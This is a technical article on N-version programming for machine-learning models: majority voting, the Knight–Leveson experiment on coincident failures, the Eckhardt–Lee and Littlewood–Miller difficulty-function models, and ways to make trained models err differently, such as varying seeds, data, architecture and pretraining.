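# N-version programming with machine-learning models: diverse models, voting and legitimate disagreement

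## What N-version programming is, and what changes with trained models

N-version programming is a way to build software that keeps working when part of it is faulty. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The programs run side by side on the same input, and a component called the *voter* compares their outputs and returns the one that most of them agree on, so that if one program has a bug, the others can outvote it. The voter can also return no output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed the method in 1977 for hand-written code. Researchers have since applied it to machine-learning models, which get their behaviour from training examples. Each of the N programs or models is called a *version*.

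### The method of 1977

Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in 1834, when "computers" were people who did calculations, that the surest check on a calculation is to have separate computers do it, and better still by different methods. Engineers later used redundancy to protect against hardware failure. Identical copies are enough for that, because parts wear out at random and three copies of a circuit seldom break in the same way at the same moment. A software bug is a design mistake that every copy of the program shares, so developers have to make each version separately.

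The work starts from a specification, which must state completely what the program has to do and leave the teams free to choose how, because any hint about the solution pushes them towards the same design and perhaps the same mistake. The specification also sets the cross-check points, where the voter compares results during the computation, and what the system does after each possible outcome, including a lack of consensus. The scheme allowed for some harmless variation from early on. Avizienis describes separate comparison rules for integers, real numbers and text, with a permitted range for numerical results and an allowance for "cosmetic" differences such as extra spaces.

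The teams must not talk to each other. A coordinating team writes the specification, answers questions in writing and keeps the correspondence. If two versions later share a fault, someone can search the record for the "fault leak", which might be a casual conversation or a flawed manual that both teams used. Avizienis also wants the teams to differ in training, algorithms, languages and tools. For one UCLA study, programmers wrote six versions of an airliner's automatic landing program, each in a different language, including Pascal, C and Prolog.

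All this effort is meant to make it unlikely that two versions produce similar wrong results at the same cross-check point. Two or more versions failing on the same input is a *coincident failure*, whether or not their wrong outputs match. Wrong outputs can win the vote if they match, but otherwise they can only leave the voter without a majority. The number of versions that must agree before the voter returns an output is the *quorum*. If too few agree, the voter returns no output, which is called an *abstention*.

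If two versions disagree, the voter can detect that something is wrong but cannot determine which version is wrong. It has to abstain, and the system must then shut down safely or use another recovery procedure. With three or more versions, the system can mask the fault and continue running.

Brian Randell's group at Newcastle developed the main rival to N-version programming at the time, the recovery block. It runs one program, applies an acceptance test to the result, and runs an alternative program only if the test fails. Developers have to write a new acceptance test for each application, whereas a voter needs only a general rule for agreement. This difference matters more with trained models, because a full acceptance test for "is there a pedestrian in this picture?" would be another pedestrian detector.

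By 1990, Avizienis had reported that software with two, three and four versions was switching trains and performing flight-control computations on airliners. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) adds nuclear reactor protection to these uses.

### What a three-way vote is worth

The basic calculation comes from hardware. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, considered three identical modules and a circuit that passes on the majority output. Let R be the probability that one module works. The vote succeeds if all three modules work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3R²(1 − R). The sum is

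3R² − 2R³.

At R = 0.9 this gives 2.43 − 1.458 = 0.972. At R = 0.4 it gives 0.48 − 0.128 = 0.352, which is worse than the 0.4 of a single module.

| Reliability of one version | Reliability of the vote | Chance that one version fails | Chance that the vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.6 | 0.648 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.844 | 0.25 | 0.156 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.1 | 0.028 |
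| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

Voting breaks even at R = 0.5. Below that, each version is wrong more often than right, and so is the majority. Near R = 1, the vote fails with a probability of about 3(1 − R)², so the benefit grows quickly as R rises. Voting cuts failures by a factor of about 3.5 at R = 0.9 and more than 30 at R = 0.99. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy is useful mainly for systems that are already reliable.

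The formula holds only under conditions that software may not meet and that trained models are even less likely to meet. Lyons and Vanderkulk assumed binary outputs, so a majority always exists. In a classifier with ten labels, two failed versions may give different wrong labels, and a voter with a quorum of two will then abstain. For such a classifier, the 0.028 at R = 0.9 is an upper bound on the probability of a wrong output, because it also includes abstentions.

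The basic formula also assumes that the voter is perfect. If everything passes through a single voter, the system cannot be more reliable than that voter. This matters little when the voter only counts equal labels. But a voter that has to decide whether two paragraphs mean the same thing will make errors, and the calculation should include them.

The condition that has caused the most trouble is *failure independence*, which means that one version's failure on a random input makes another's no more likely. In Bishop's terms, the probability that both fail is then the product of their separate failure probabilities, or 0.01 for two versions at R = 0.9. Bishop calls this a much stronger assumption than the belief that separate teams will make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested it on 27 separately written programs and rejected it. If three versions at R = 0.9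 failed on exactly the same inputs, voting would still give R = 0.9, the same as using one version.

A designer who mainly fears wrong outputs may do better with two versions than with three. Bishop compares a masking triple with a fail-safe pair, in which the system takes a safe action whenever the two versions disagree. If each version has a 0.9 chance of containing no fault, the triple has a 0.97 chance of masking any faults, and the pair has a 0.99 chance of being safe, because it is unsafe only if both versions are faulty. However, the pair stops the system whenever only one version is wrong. If 0.9 is instead each version's reliability on a single input, and failures are independent, this happens on 18% of inputs.

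### What changes when the versions are trained

The simplest trained counterpart of a three-version program is a traffic-sign recogniser in which three image classifiers each make a prediction and the majority decides. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) starts from this design, and Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* sets out the general case. Much changes with trained models, but the reason for not using copies still holds, since a second copy of the same model makes the same error on the same input.

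Cost is the obvious difference. The classical method needs N teams of programmers, and critics held that the result did not justify the expense. Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020), in *N-Version Programming for ML Components*, point out that further trained versions need only extra computation, not extra programming. A developer can change the network's structure or the random choices made in training, then retrain it. They use a mathematical model to consider what even hundreds of versions might achieve. However, every version still has to run on every input, and Machida notes that preparing and maintaining several different models is often very expensive. The saving is also no longer limited to trained models. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 usable programs from one specification. The programs' failures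 still coincided, but three-version votes failed less often on average than single programs.

Training examples also largely replace the specification. A programmer works from a statement of what the program must do, while a model learns from a set of inputs with the desired outputs. Machida notes that a model's errors come mainly from the data and the learning algorithm rather than from slips in the code. Usually no document covers the inputs between and beyond the examples. When a model misreads a sign half hidden by snow, a developer cannot point to a faulty line of code and often cannot say which requirement the model broke. The training set also replaces the specification as the one thing all versions have in common. Several models that learn from the same mislabelled pictures may well make the same mistakes, just as several teams may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

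Trained models are also sensitive to small changes in their input, and Machida proposes using this as a second source of diversity. Two cameras at different angles photograph the same traffic light, and a model that errs on one picture may be right on the other, so even a single model can supply two answers. Avizienis's original scheme excludes this because its execution environment has to guarantee that all versions receive consistent inputs. *N-version Machine Learning System*, from the Laboratory for System Dependability, gives an example on handwritten zeros. Three different kinds of classifier all failed on only two of 980 samples, and one neural network, given the original images along with noisy and slightly rotated copies, failed on all three forms of just one sample. These counts are the fewest errors that any combination of the three outputs could make, since they include only samples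 on which all three were wrong. A majority vote also fails on every sample where two of the three are wrong.

Trained models also start from a lower level of reliability. Engineers count the reliability of conventional critical software in "nines", as in 0.999 or 0.99999, while Gujarati and colleagues gave 75 to 90 per cent as a common range of accuracy for neural networks. Models have improved a good deal since 2020, but the figures show how much voting may have to improve reliability. If versions fail independently, a majority vote among three with an accuracy of 0.75 each gives 0.844, and getting from 0.9 to 0.999 takes nine versions. In practice, their failures are probably not independent. Errors are an expected part of a trained version's operation, so the voter will be needed all the time, not only on the rare occasion when a dormant bug is triggered.

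Voting is hard with trained models because two correct models can give different outputs. Two correct programs might differ in the last decimal place, but the specification set the permitted difference. Two correct detectors may draw slightly different boxes around the same car, and two correct language models will seldom write the same paragraph. *Legitimate disagreement* occurs when versions give different outputs and none is wrong by the task's own standard. It takes several forms, and some involve more than small differences.

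When the outputs are numbers, the designer has to choose a *tolerance*, the largest difference between two outputs that the voter still counts as agreement. Suppose two models estimate the distance to the car ahead as 41.8 and 42.3 metres. With a tolerance of 0.1 metres, the voter reports a conflict, even though the difference doesn't affect when the brakes should come on. With a tolerance of 10 metres, the voter counts these outputs as agreeing, but it would also miss a 9-metre error by one of the models. This trade-off between false alarms and missed errors is worse when harmless differences and real errors are similar in size. The training examples don't determine the boundary between them, so someone has to set it based on what the output is for.

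### How the aim differs from ensemble learning

Machine learning already has several established ways to combine models. Bagging trains models on random resamples of the data and pools their predictions. Boosting trains models one after another, each concentrating on the cases the earlier ones got wrong. Stacking trains a further model to combine the outputs of the others. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes these methods as ways of improving prediction accuracy. An N-version system may contain the same models and will return the same answer on some inputs, but it is judged by a different standard of success.

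Ordinary ensemble learning aims for the highest average accuracy. Nagao and Machida define the reliability of an N-version system as the probability that it does not output an error, and a withheld output does not count as an error. In an invented example with 1,000 inputs, an ensemble that always answers gets 970 right and 30 wrong, while an N-version system built from the same models gets 950 right, abstains on 45 and gets 5 wrong. The N-version system has lower accuracy (0.95 rather than 0.97) but higher reliability (0.995 rather than 0.97). Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after an abstention. The 45 abstentions are acceptable if a car can slow down or a doctor can read the doubtful scans. Reliability can mislead on its own, because a system that abstained on every input would have a reliability of 1.

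Masking a fault can conflict with detecting one. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) associates voting with masking failures, while the objective in a functionally safe system is to avoid dangerous situations, which in classification typically arise from false positives. A vote that keeps the service running is not necessarily the safest way to use the outputs of three classifiers. For example, if two classifiers label the road as clear and the third detects a child, few engineers would want the system to follow the majority.

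The remaining aim, to support a claim about how reliable the system is, has no close counterpart in ordinary ensemble practice. It arises in a safety case, a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) judges that sensors based on machine learning are likely to need other measures, such as diversity, to reach acceptable levels. Such a claim needs more than the accuracy of the final output. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) separates a vote's absolute reliability from its redundancy effectiveness, which is the fraction of the gain expected under independence that the vote achieves. Three versions, each with a reliability of 0.9, should gain 0.072 from voting if they fail independently. If the vote's measured reliability is 0.918, the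 gain is 0.018 and the effectiveness is a quarter. Strong models that fail together can have high absolute reliability but low redundancy effectiveness, in which case most of the reliability comes from the individual models and little from the vote.

That calculation starts from the average version, which a buyer would not choose. The fair comparison is with the *best single model*, the most accurate version used alone. If three versions have reliabilities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.8 and fail independently, a majority vote has a reliability of 0.944. This is far above their average of 0.85 but slightly below the first version's 0.95. Dependence between failures will usually make voting compare worse, and building the versions carefully does not show how much dependence is left. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends diversity as a way to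 reduce the trust that a vehicle's designers must place in any single model. It also advises them not to assume independence, and to base their view of failure correlation on experimental data where possible.

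## Why separately made versions fail on the same inputs

Before 1986, several groups had found the same fault in two versions of a program, but Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the first experiment designed to test whether versions fail independently. A model published in 1985 explains how versions can fail on the same inputs even if the teams never communicate, and it applies to trained models as well as to programmers.

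### The experiment

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification, for a task that came from an aerospace company. Each program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions on them, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work and answered their questions by email. An earlier study had used the same problem, so they could remove ambiguities it had exposed. Some apparent failures in that study also seemed to come only from doing the arithmetic in a different order, so every student received the same function for comparing real numbers with limited precision.

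A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random test cases. Each program got a different 200, because a shared set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against a "gold" program that had already been tested on several million cases. They counted a failure whenever a version crashed or any of its 241 true-or-false results differed from the gold program's.

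Individually, the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

To see how many coincident failures chance alone would produce, let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

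P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one fails follows in the same way, and the probability of a coincident failure is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over n inputs the expected number is nP. If K is the number observed, the test statistic is

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

which measures the excess in standard deviations. The 27 failure rates imply about 126 coincident failures in a million inputs. With K = 1,255, z comes to 100.51, and anything above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Since z grows with the number of tests, the tenfold excess gives a better idea of the practical harm.

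Some combinations were much worse than the total suggests. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14, both from Irvine, failed on all of them too. A vote among these three would have been no better than version 7 alone.

Voting still helped on average. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a three-version system, about 17 times lower. If the versions had failed independently, the three-version rate would have been roughly 0.000001. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions.

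### The shared faults

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. One of these shared faults was in a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. In another shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. This mistake made two or more versions fail together on only eight inputs, so a shared fault doesn't necessarily cause many coincident failures.

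Versions can fail on the same inputs even when their errors differ, so preventing common mistakes may not prevent all coincident failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced failures back to the code and found that apparently different logical errors also caused versions to fail together. They concluded that some special cases among the inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* reported a similar result for 20 programs from another experiment, where both conceptually related and unrelated errors led to coincident failures.

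### The dispute

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the experiment as a test of N-version programming. They called the programming process casual, the acceptance test too small and the problem too simple. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 pages in their own flight-control study at UCLA. In that study they had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. They argued that a more rigorous process would also have removed most of the faults in the versions written at Virginia and Irvine.

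Knight and Leveson replied that students had written the UCLA programs too, and that the longer specification prescribed algorithms, which left less room for diversity. Their better argument is that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often versions fail on the same input, and the UCLA group had published no failure rates. NASA researchers, including Kelly, later ran the test on 20 programs written under a process close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Ron and colleagues rejected it again in their 2026 repetition with coding agents.

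Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failed whenever two versions failed, even if the wrong outputs differed and the voter would have abstained. They answered that if abstaining didn't count as failure, a program could become perfectly reliable by always aborting. Whether it should count depends on the system, since an interceptor that doesn't launch has failed but a train that stops at a red signal may not have. This choice doesn't affect the test of independence, which counts all coincident failures.

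It is less certain how large the effect is in other programs. Bishop describes a mechanism called error masking that may have inflated it. Suppose a program should raise an alarm if any of several conditions holds, and it computes one condition wrongly. The error is visible only when all the other conditions are false, because otherwise the alarm sounds anyway. An unrelated error in a second version is hidden or visible on the same inputs. If the correct answer is "no alarm" on 5% of inputs, the two versions fail together about 20 times as often as independence predicts. The launch problem contains many such either-or conditions, and Bishop suggests it could be something of a worst case.

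However, the NASA and UCLA problems left little room for masking, and dependent failures still limited the benefit of voting. For NASA's 20 programs, Bishop cites an estimate that the average three-version system reduced failures only by a factor of four compared with a single version, though figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of 30. A later flight-control experiment, with a stricter process and fewer shared faults, achieved a factor of about 13, or 58 if the voter also corrected errors during the computation. So the defenders were probably right that a good process reduces shared faults, but they had no evidence that it makes failures independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software.

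### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treat a version as a random draw from all the programs that a population of programmers might write to the specification. The chance that such a version fails on input x is θ(x), which later authors call the difficulty function. Eckhardt and Lee assume ideal isolation, in which no draw influences the next.

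For a fixed input x, two versions then both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)². In operation the inputs vary, so we have to average over them. One version fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs that the system will meet, and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]², and therefore

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The second is a variance, which can't be negative, so two versions from the same population fail together, on average, at least as often as independence predicts. The rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Perfect isolation makes the versions' failures independent on each particular input, but not on a random input. If one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

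Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.41. One version fails with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05. Two versions both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169. If their failures were independent, this probability would be 0.05² = 0.0025. The difference, 0.0144, is the variance of θ across inputs. A two-of-three vote fails on input x with probability 3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³.

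| Inputs | One version fails | Two versions both fail | Two-of-three vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90%) | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Hard (10%) | 41% | 16.8% | 36.6% |
| All | 5% | 1.69% | 3.7% |
| All, if failures were independent | 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% |

Voting cuts the failure rate on easy inputs by a factor of more than 30 but barely changes it on hard inputs, which account for over 99% of the vote's failures. When one version fails, the chance that a second fails on the same input is 0.0169 / 0.05, or about 34%, rather than the 5% expected if they failed independently. This happens even though no one in the example copied anyone else's work or relied on a shared, flawed manual.

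Adding versions does little here. With five, the majority fails on about 3.3% of inputs, compared with 0.1% if failures were independent. If θ on the hard inputs were 0.6 instead of 0.41, adding versions would eventually raise the failure rate. One version would then fail on 6.9% of inputs, a vote among three on 6.5%, among five on 6.8% and among seven on 7.1%. On inputs that most versions get wrong, a vote among more versions is more likely to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee give cases of this kind, in which an intermediate number of versions is best.

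A low failure rate doesn't make versions independent either, because independence depends on how evenly the failures are spread across inputs. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on only 0.02% of inputs. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, but a designer who assumed independence would have used five.

### Versions made by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw all versions from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each version come from a different development method, which might mean another programming language or another way of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function. If methods A and B have the functions θ_A and θ_B, the two versions fail together with probability

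E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If those inputs tend to be easier for the other method, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. If the two functions are identical, the covariance is the variance, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

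Suppose that method A has the difficulty function from the worked example, and that a different, non-overlapping 10% of inputs is hard for method B. Each version still fails on 5% of inputs, but the chance that both fail drops from 1.69% to 0.09%, which is below the 0.25% expected if failures were independent. With a third method whose hard inputs overlap with neither A's nor B's, a two-of-three vote fails on about 0.27% of inputs, compared with 3.7% when all three versions share the same hard inputs.

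It is unclear whether real methods ever divide the difficulty so neatly. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Particular faults can still behave this way, though. Bishop describes pairs of faults in reactor-protection programs where one program's fault only turned a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's only turned a correct 1 into a 0, so the two could never fail together. The same would be true of two pedestrian detectors if one made only false alarms and the other only missed people.

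A designer also has to consider reliability as well as covariance. If method B produces much less reliable versions than method A, two versions made by A may be the better pair, even though they share their hard inputs. A result about pairs need not hold for majority votes. Suppose three kinds of input each make up 1% of the total. Version X always fails on the first and second kinds, Y on the second and third, and Z on the first and third. Each version fails on 2% of inputs and any two fail together on only 1%, so every pair looks usefully diverse. But two of the three versions fail on each kind, so the majority vote fails on 3% of inputs, more than any version alone. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in a two-of-three system.

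### What the quantities mean for trained models

For conventional software, θ is mostly theoretical because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, estimating it would take many separately written programs. With trained models, a developer can estimate it by running the same training procedure 50 times with different random choices and recording the fraction of the 50 models that get each test input wrong. The average of these fractions estimates E[θ], the ordinary error rate. Their variance estimates Var(θ), after a correction for the chance variation from using only 50 models. The test inputs must occur in the same proportions as in real use, since extra hard cases would change both estimates.

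Whatever the 50 models share is part of the procedure and affects θ. If they all learn from one set of pictures that contains few snow-covered signs, θ will probably be high on those signs, however many times the developer retrains. The models are isolated in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, since no training run influences another, but the gap in the data still adds to the variance. Two models trained on different data have a low covariance only if the gaps in their data differ.

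Shared labelling errors can be worse than shared gaps. If the people who labelled the training pictures marked every cyclist at night as a pedestrian, models that learn this well will have a θ close to 1 on such pictures, where extra versions make the vote worse. If the same people labelled the test set, the measured θ on those pictures will be close to 0, and the failure will be missing from both the error rate and the variance. Conversely, where two labels are equally defensible but the test set accepts only one, legitimate disagreement counts as failure and makes the measured variance too high.

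Pretraining is a long first stage of training on broad data, and developers often adapt one pretrained model to many tasks. Versions built from the same pretrained model share an influence chosen once for all of them. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When Does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extend both models to developments that share influences such as corrections to a specification or a common set of test cases. Suppose that half of the available pretrained models work well in fog and half badly, and that a version fails on a certain foggy picture with probability 0.02 if its base is good and 0.18 if it is bad. The average is 0.1, so two versions whose bases the developer picked separately both fail with probability 0.1² = 0.01. If they share a base, the probability is the average of 0.02² and 0.18², or 0.0164. The difference is the variance of θ over the possible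 choices of base, and it adds to the variance over inputs.

Sharing can still make a system more reliable. Salako and Strigini point out that a shared element may make each version less likely to fail while making their failures more likely to coincide, and the system's reliability depends on both effects. If a stronger shared base halved the two probabilities in the fog example to 0.01 and 0.09, two versions would both fail with probability 0.0041. This is less than half the figure for the weaker, separately chosen bases, even though the failures are still dependent.

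Making each version more reliable can also reduce the benefit of voting. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Knight and Leveson had suspected that compilers and ordinary tests catch one-off slips but leave misconceptions that several programmers share. Further training may have the same effect on models if it removes errors on easy inputs first. In the worked example, suppose it removes all the errors on easy inputs and none of those on hard inputs. A single version's failure rate then falls from 5% to 4.1%, while that of the two-of-three vote falls only from 3.69% to 3.66%. Voting prevented about a quarter of a single version's failures before the extra training, and it prevents about a tenth afterwards.

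## How to make trained models err differently

A developer can change almost anything about a trained version, from the random numbers that start its training to the camera that supplies its pictures. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the aim is a second version for which different inputs are difficult. Some changes achieve this much better than others, and many also make the version less accurate.

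Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared ways to make image classifiers err differently in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They measured *error inconsistency*, the fraction of test inputs on which exactly one of two models is right. For two models with 76% accuracy, it would be about 36% if they failed independently and zero if they always failed together.

The researchers drew on 82 models and tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They paired a ResNet-50, a very common image network, with other models and averaged the two models' scores for each label. The ResNet-50 alone was right on about 76.5% of the pictures. In the main comparison, every partner had an accuracy of 74 to 78%, so a gain could not come simply from a stronger partner.

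| What differs from the ResNet-50 | Error inconsistency | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| Training settings | 8.5–11.3% | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% | 77.5–79.7% |
| Training objective, same data | 12.5–12.8% | 77.9–78.4% |
| Pretraining data, usually with other changes | 12.5–23.0% | 79.7–83.4% |

Pairs of models whose training differed more had less correlated errors and performed better together, but even the most different pair was well short of 36%. The table's rows also overlap, because a new architecture usually needs new training settings. The models in the last row often differed in architecture and objective as well as data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the data.

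In *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) more recently tested 20 strategies on 14 datasets. They used graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another, using the links and each item's own features. They found much the same order. Changing the seed made the least difference, followed by changing the training settings and then the architecture, while changing the training data made the most.

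### Seeds and training data

The random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. Changing the seed doesn't lower expected accuracy, and it can make versions differ in the errors that depend on chance in a single training run, typically on borderline inputs. Everything else, including the data, labels and architecture, stays the same, so the versions come from one population in Eckhardt and Lee's sense and have the same difficulty function. Changing the training settings can add a little more diversity. On a dataset of Amazon product ratings, Deng and colleagues nearly doubled error inconsistency by changing the dropout rate, the share of units switched off at random during training, from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75.

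Training each version on a different sample of the data can keep the versions from sharing faults that come from particular examples, such as a handful of wrong labels. It doesn't make up for a shortage in the whole dataset. If the dataset has only 40 snow-covered signs, two disjoint halves will have about 20 each, and both versions may do worse on such signs than a single model trained on everything.

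Deng and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy by splitting the training data at random into two halves. Compared with a model trained on all the data, accuracy fell by about 1 point on two datasets, by 2.2 and 4.3 points on two others, and by 10.9 points on the Amazon ratings. On one of the datasets that lost only about 1 point, error inconsistency was 21.4%, compared with 15.9% for a change of seed. That increase might justify losing 1 point of accuracy, but a loss of 10.9 points would be hard to recover by voting.

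Training image models on different data has had discouraging results. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Nixon and colleagues that networks trained on random resamples did no better together than one network trained on the full dataset. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) tested ensembles of diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. One of its strategies was to train the members on different subsets of the data, and it concludes that more varied predictions were not enough by themselves to improve the ensemble. Disjoint data is still useful against poisoning, because a planted example then reaches only one version.

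A developer can also divide the data by kind. Deng and colleagues sorted items by how many of their neighbours had the same label, and trained one model on each half. On the Amazon ratings, each specialist beat the fully trained model by an average of 18.3 points on its own kind of item. Error inconsistency, the share of items that exactly one of the two specialists got wrong, reached 58.8%. This looks like the ideal case in Littlewood and Miller's model, but it suits a system that sends each item to the right specialist better than one that votes, because the two votes would include one wrong answer on more than half the items. Sorting the items also required their true labels, which a system in use doesn't have.

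### Labels from different annotators

Versions can also learn from the same pictures, with different people labelling them for each version. This should keep one annotator's slips and habits, including systematic mistakes like the mislabelled night-time cyclists, from reaching every version. But the annotators still label the same pictures and usually follow the same written instructions. If the instructions don't say whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a cyclist, several annotators may settle on the same wrong reading.

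The drawback of training each version on a different annotator's labels depends on what the developer would otherwise have done with the extra labels. Suppose three annotators each mislabel 10% of pictures, independently, and there are only two possible labels. The majority label is then wrong on 2.8% of pictures, by the same formula as for three versions. Giving each version one annotator's labels keeps the versions separate, but each learns from data with 10% of its labels wrong. Neither Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues varied the annotators, so their results don't show whether keeping the versions separate makes up for the extra label errors. Annotators may also disagree because a picture allows two readings, in which case the versions will learn to disagree legitimately.

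### Architecture and learning algorithm

Using models with different architectures, or layouts of layers and connections, can keep them from sharing faults that come from how a network processes an input. For example, a convolutional network such as a ResNet processes a picture by combining information from small neighbouring patches, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the picture directly.

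*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) tested both kinds on ImageNet pictures with artificial damage. When lines were drawn across the pictures, a ResNet-50 fell from 75.9% to 35.0% accuracy, while a large vision transformer fell only from 80.9% to 61.3%. Size didn't explain the difference, since a transformer with 28 million adjustable weights kept 55.3% accuracy and a convolutional network with 60 million kept 40.2%.

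So the architecture changes how hard some inputs are, but this doesn't make the two kinds of model useful to combine. If the transformer is right on nearly every damaged picture that the ResNet gets right, the ResNet adds little. Deng and colleagues found a similar case on a set of patents linked by citations, where they paired a network that uses the direction of the links with one that ignores it. Error inconsistency was 34.1%, nearly three times the 12.0% for a change of seed. Yet the share of items that at least one model got right was only 7.9 points above the accuracy of the better model, compared with 6.0 points for a change of seed. The first network was right on many items that the second got wrong, but the reverse was rare. Error inconsistency counts both cases alike, so a designer should look at them separately.

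Versions with different architectures usually still share their data and labels, and sometimes their weights. Rosales and colleagues extracted 11 networks of different widths and depths from one large trained network and formed all 165 possible groups of three. No group improved on its best member by more than 0.04%.

Using a different learning algorithm, such as a set of decision trees in place of a neural network, is a larger change of the same kind. It can reduce the overlap in errors that come from the form of rule a model can learn, but it doesn't remove gaps or labelling errors in the data. The alternatives to neural networks usually lose little accuracy on simple tasks like recognising handwritten digits, but they are much less accurate on photographs, which can rule them out.

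### Pretraining and inputs

The largest differences in the table came from models that were pretrained differently. CLIP and ALIGN learned from large collections of pictures with accompanying text, using a contrastive objective, which rewards a model for matching each picture with its own text rather than another picture's. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues paired ALIGN (75.5%) with the ResNet-50 (76.5%), the pair reached 83.4%. A version of CLIP did better than the ResNet-50 on categories of human-made things but worse on nature.

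The individual results leave it unclear whether the new data caused the difference. A model pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with ordinary labels had an error inconsistency of 12.5%, and one trained on ImageNet itself with a contrastive objective had 12.8%. Both figures are within the range for a change of architecture. Only the three models that changed both the data and the objective exceeded that range. The two with the highest figures had also never trained on ImageNet's labels, so shared labels may explain part of the overlap between the other models' errors, but this comparison isn't enough to confirm it.

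Few developers can afford to pretrain several large models, so most choose from existing ones. Large training sets collected from the web may overlap, and companies often don't publish what they used. Models from different suppliers can still fail on the same problems. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the successes and failures of five language models on 500 calculation problems had pairwise correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65.

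The last option is to change the input. A second sensor can keep a measurement fault, such as glare on one lens, from affecting every model, and a radar or laser scanner may detect an object that is too dark for a camera. Both sensors still miss a child who is completely hidden behind a van. Rotating or blurring a copy of one picture is cheaper than adding a sensor, but it can't restore what the camera failed to record, and the model may be less accurate on altered pictures.

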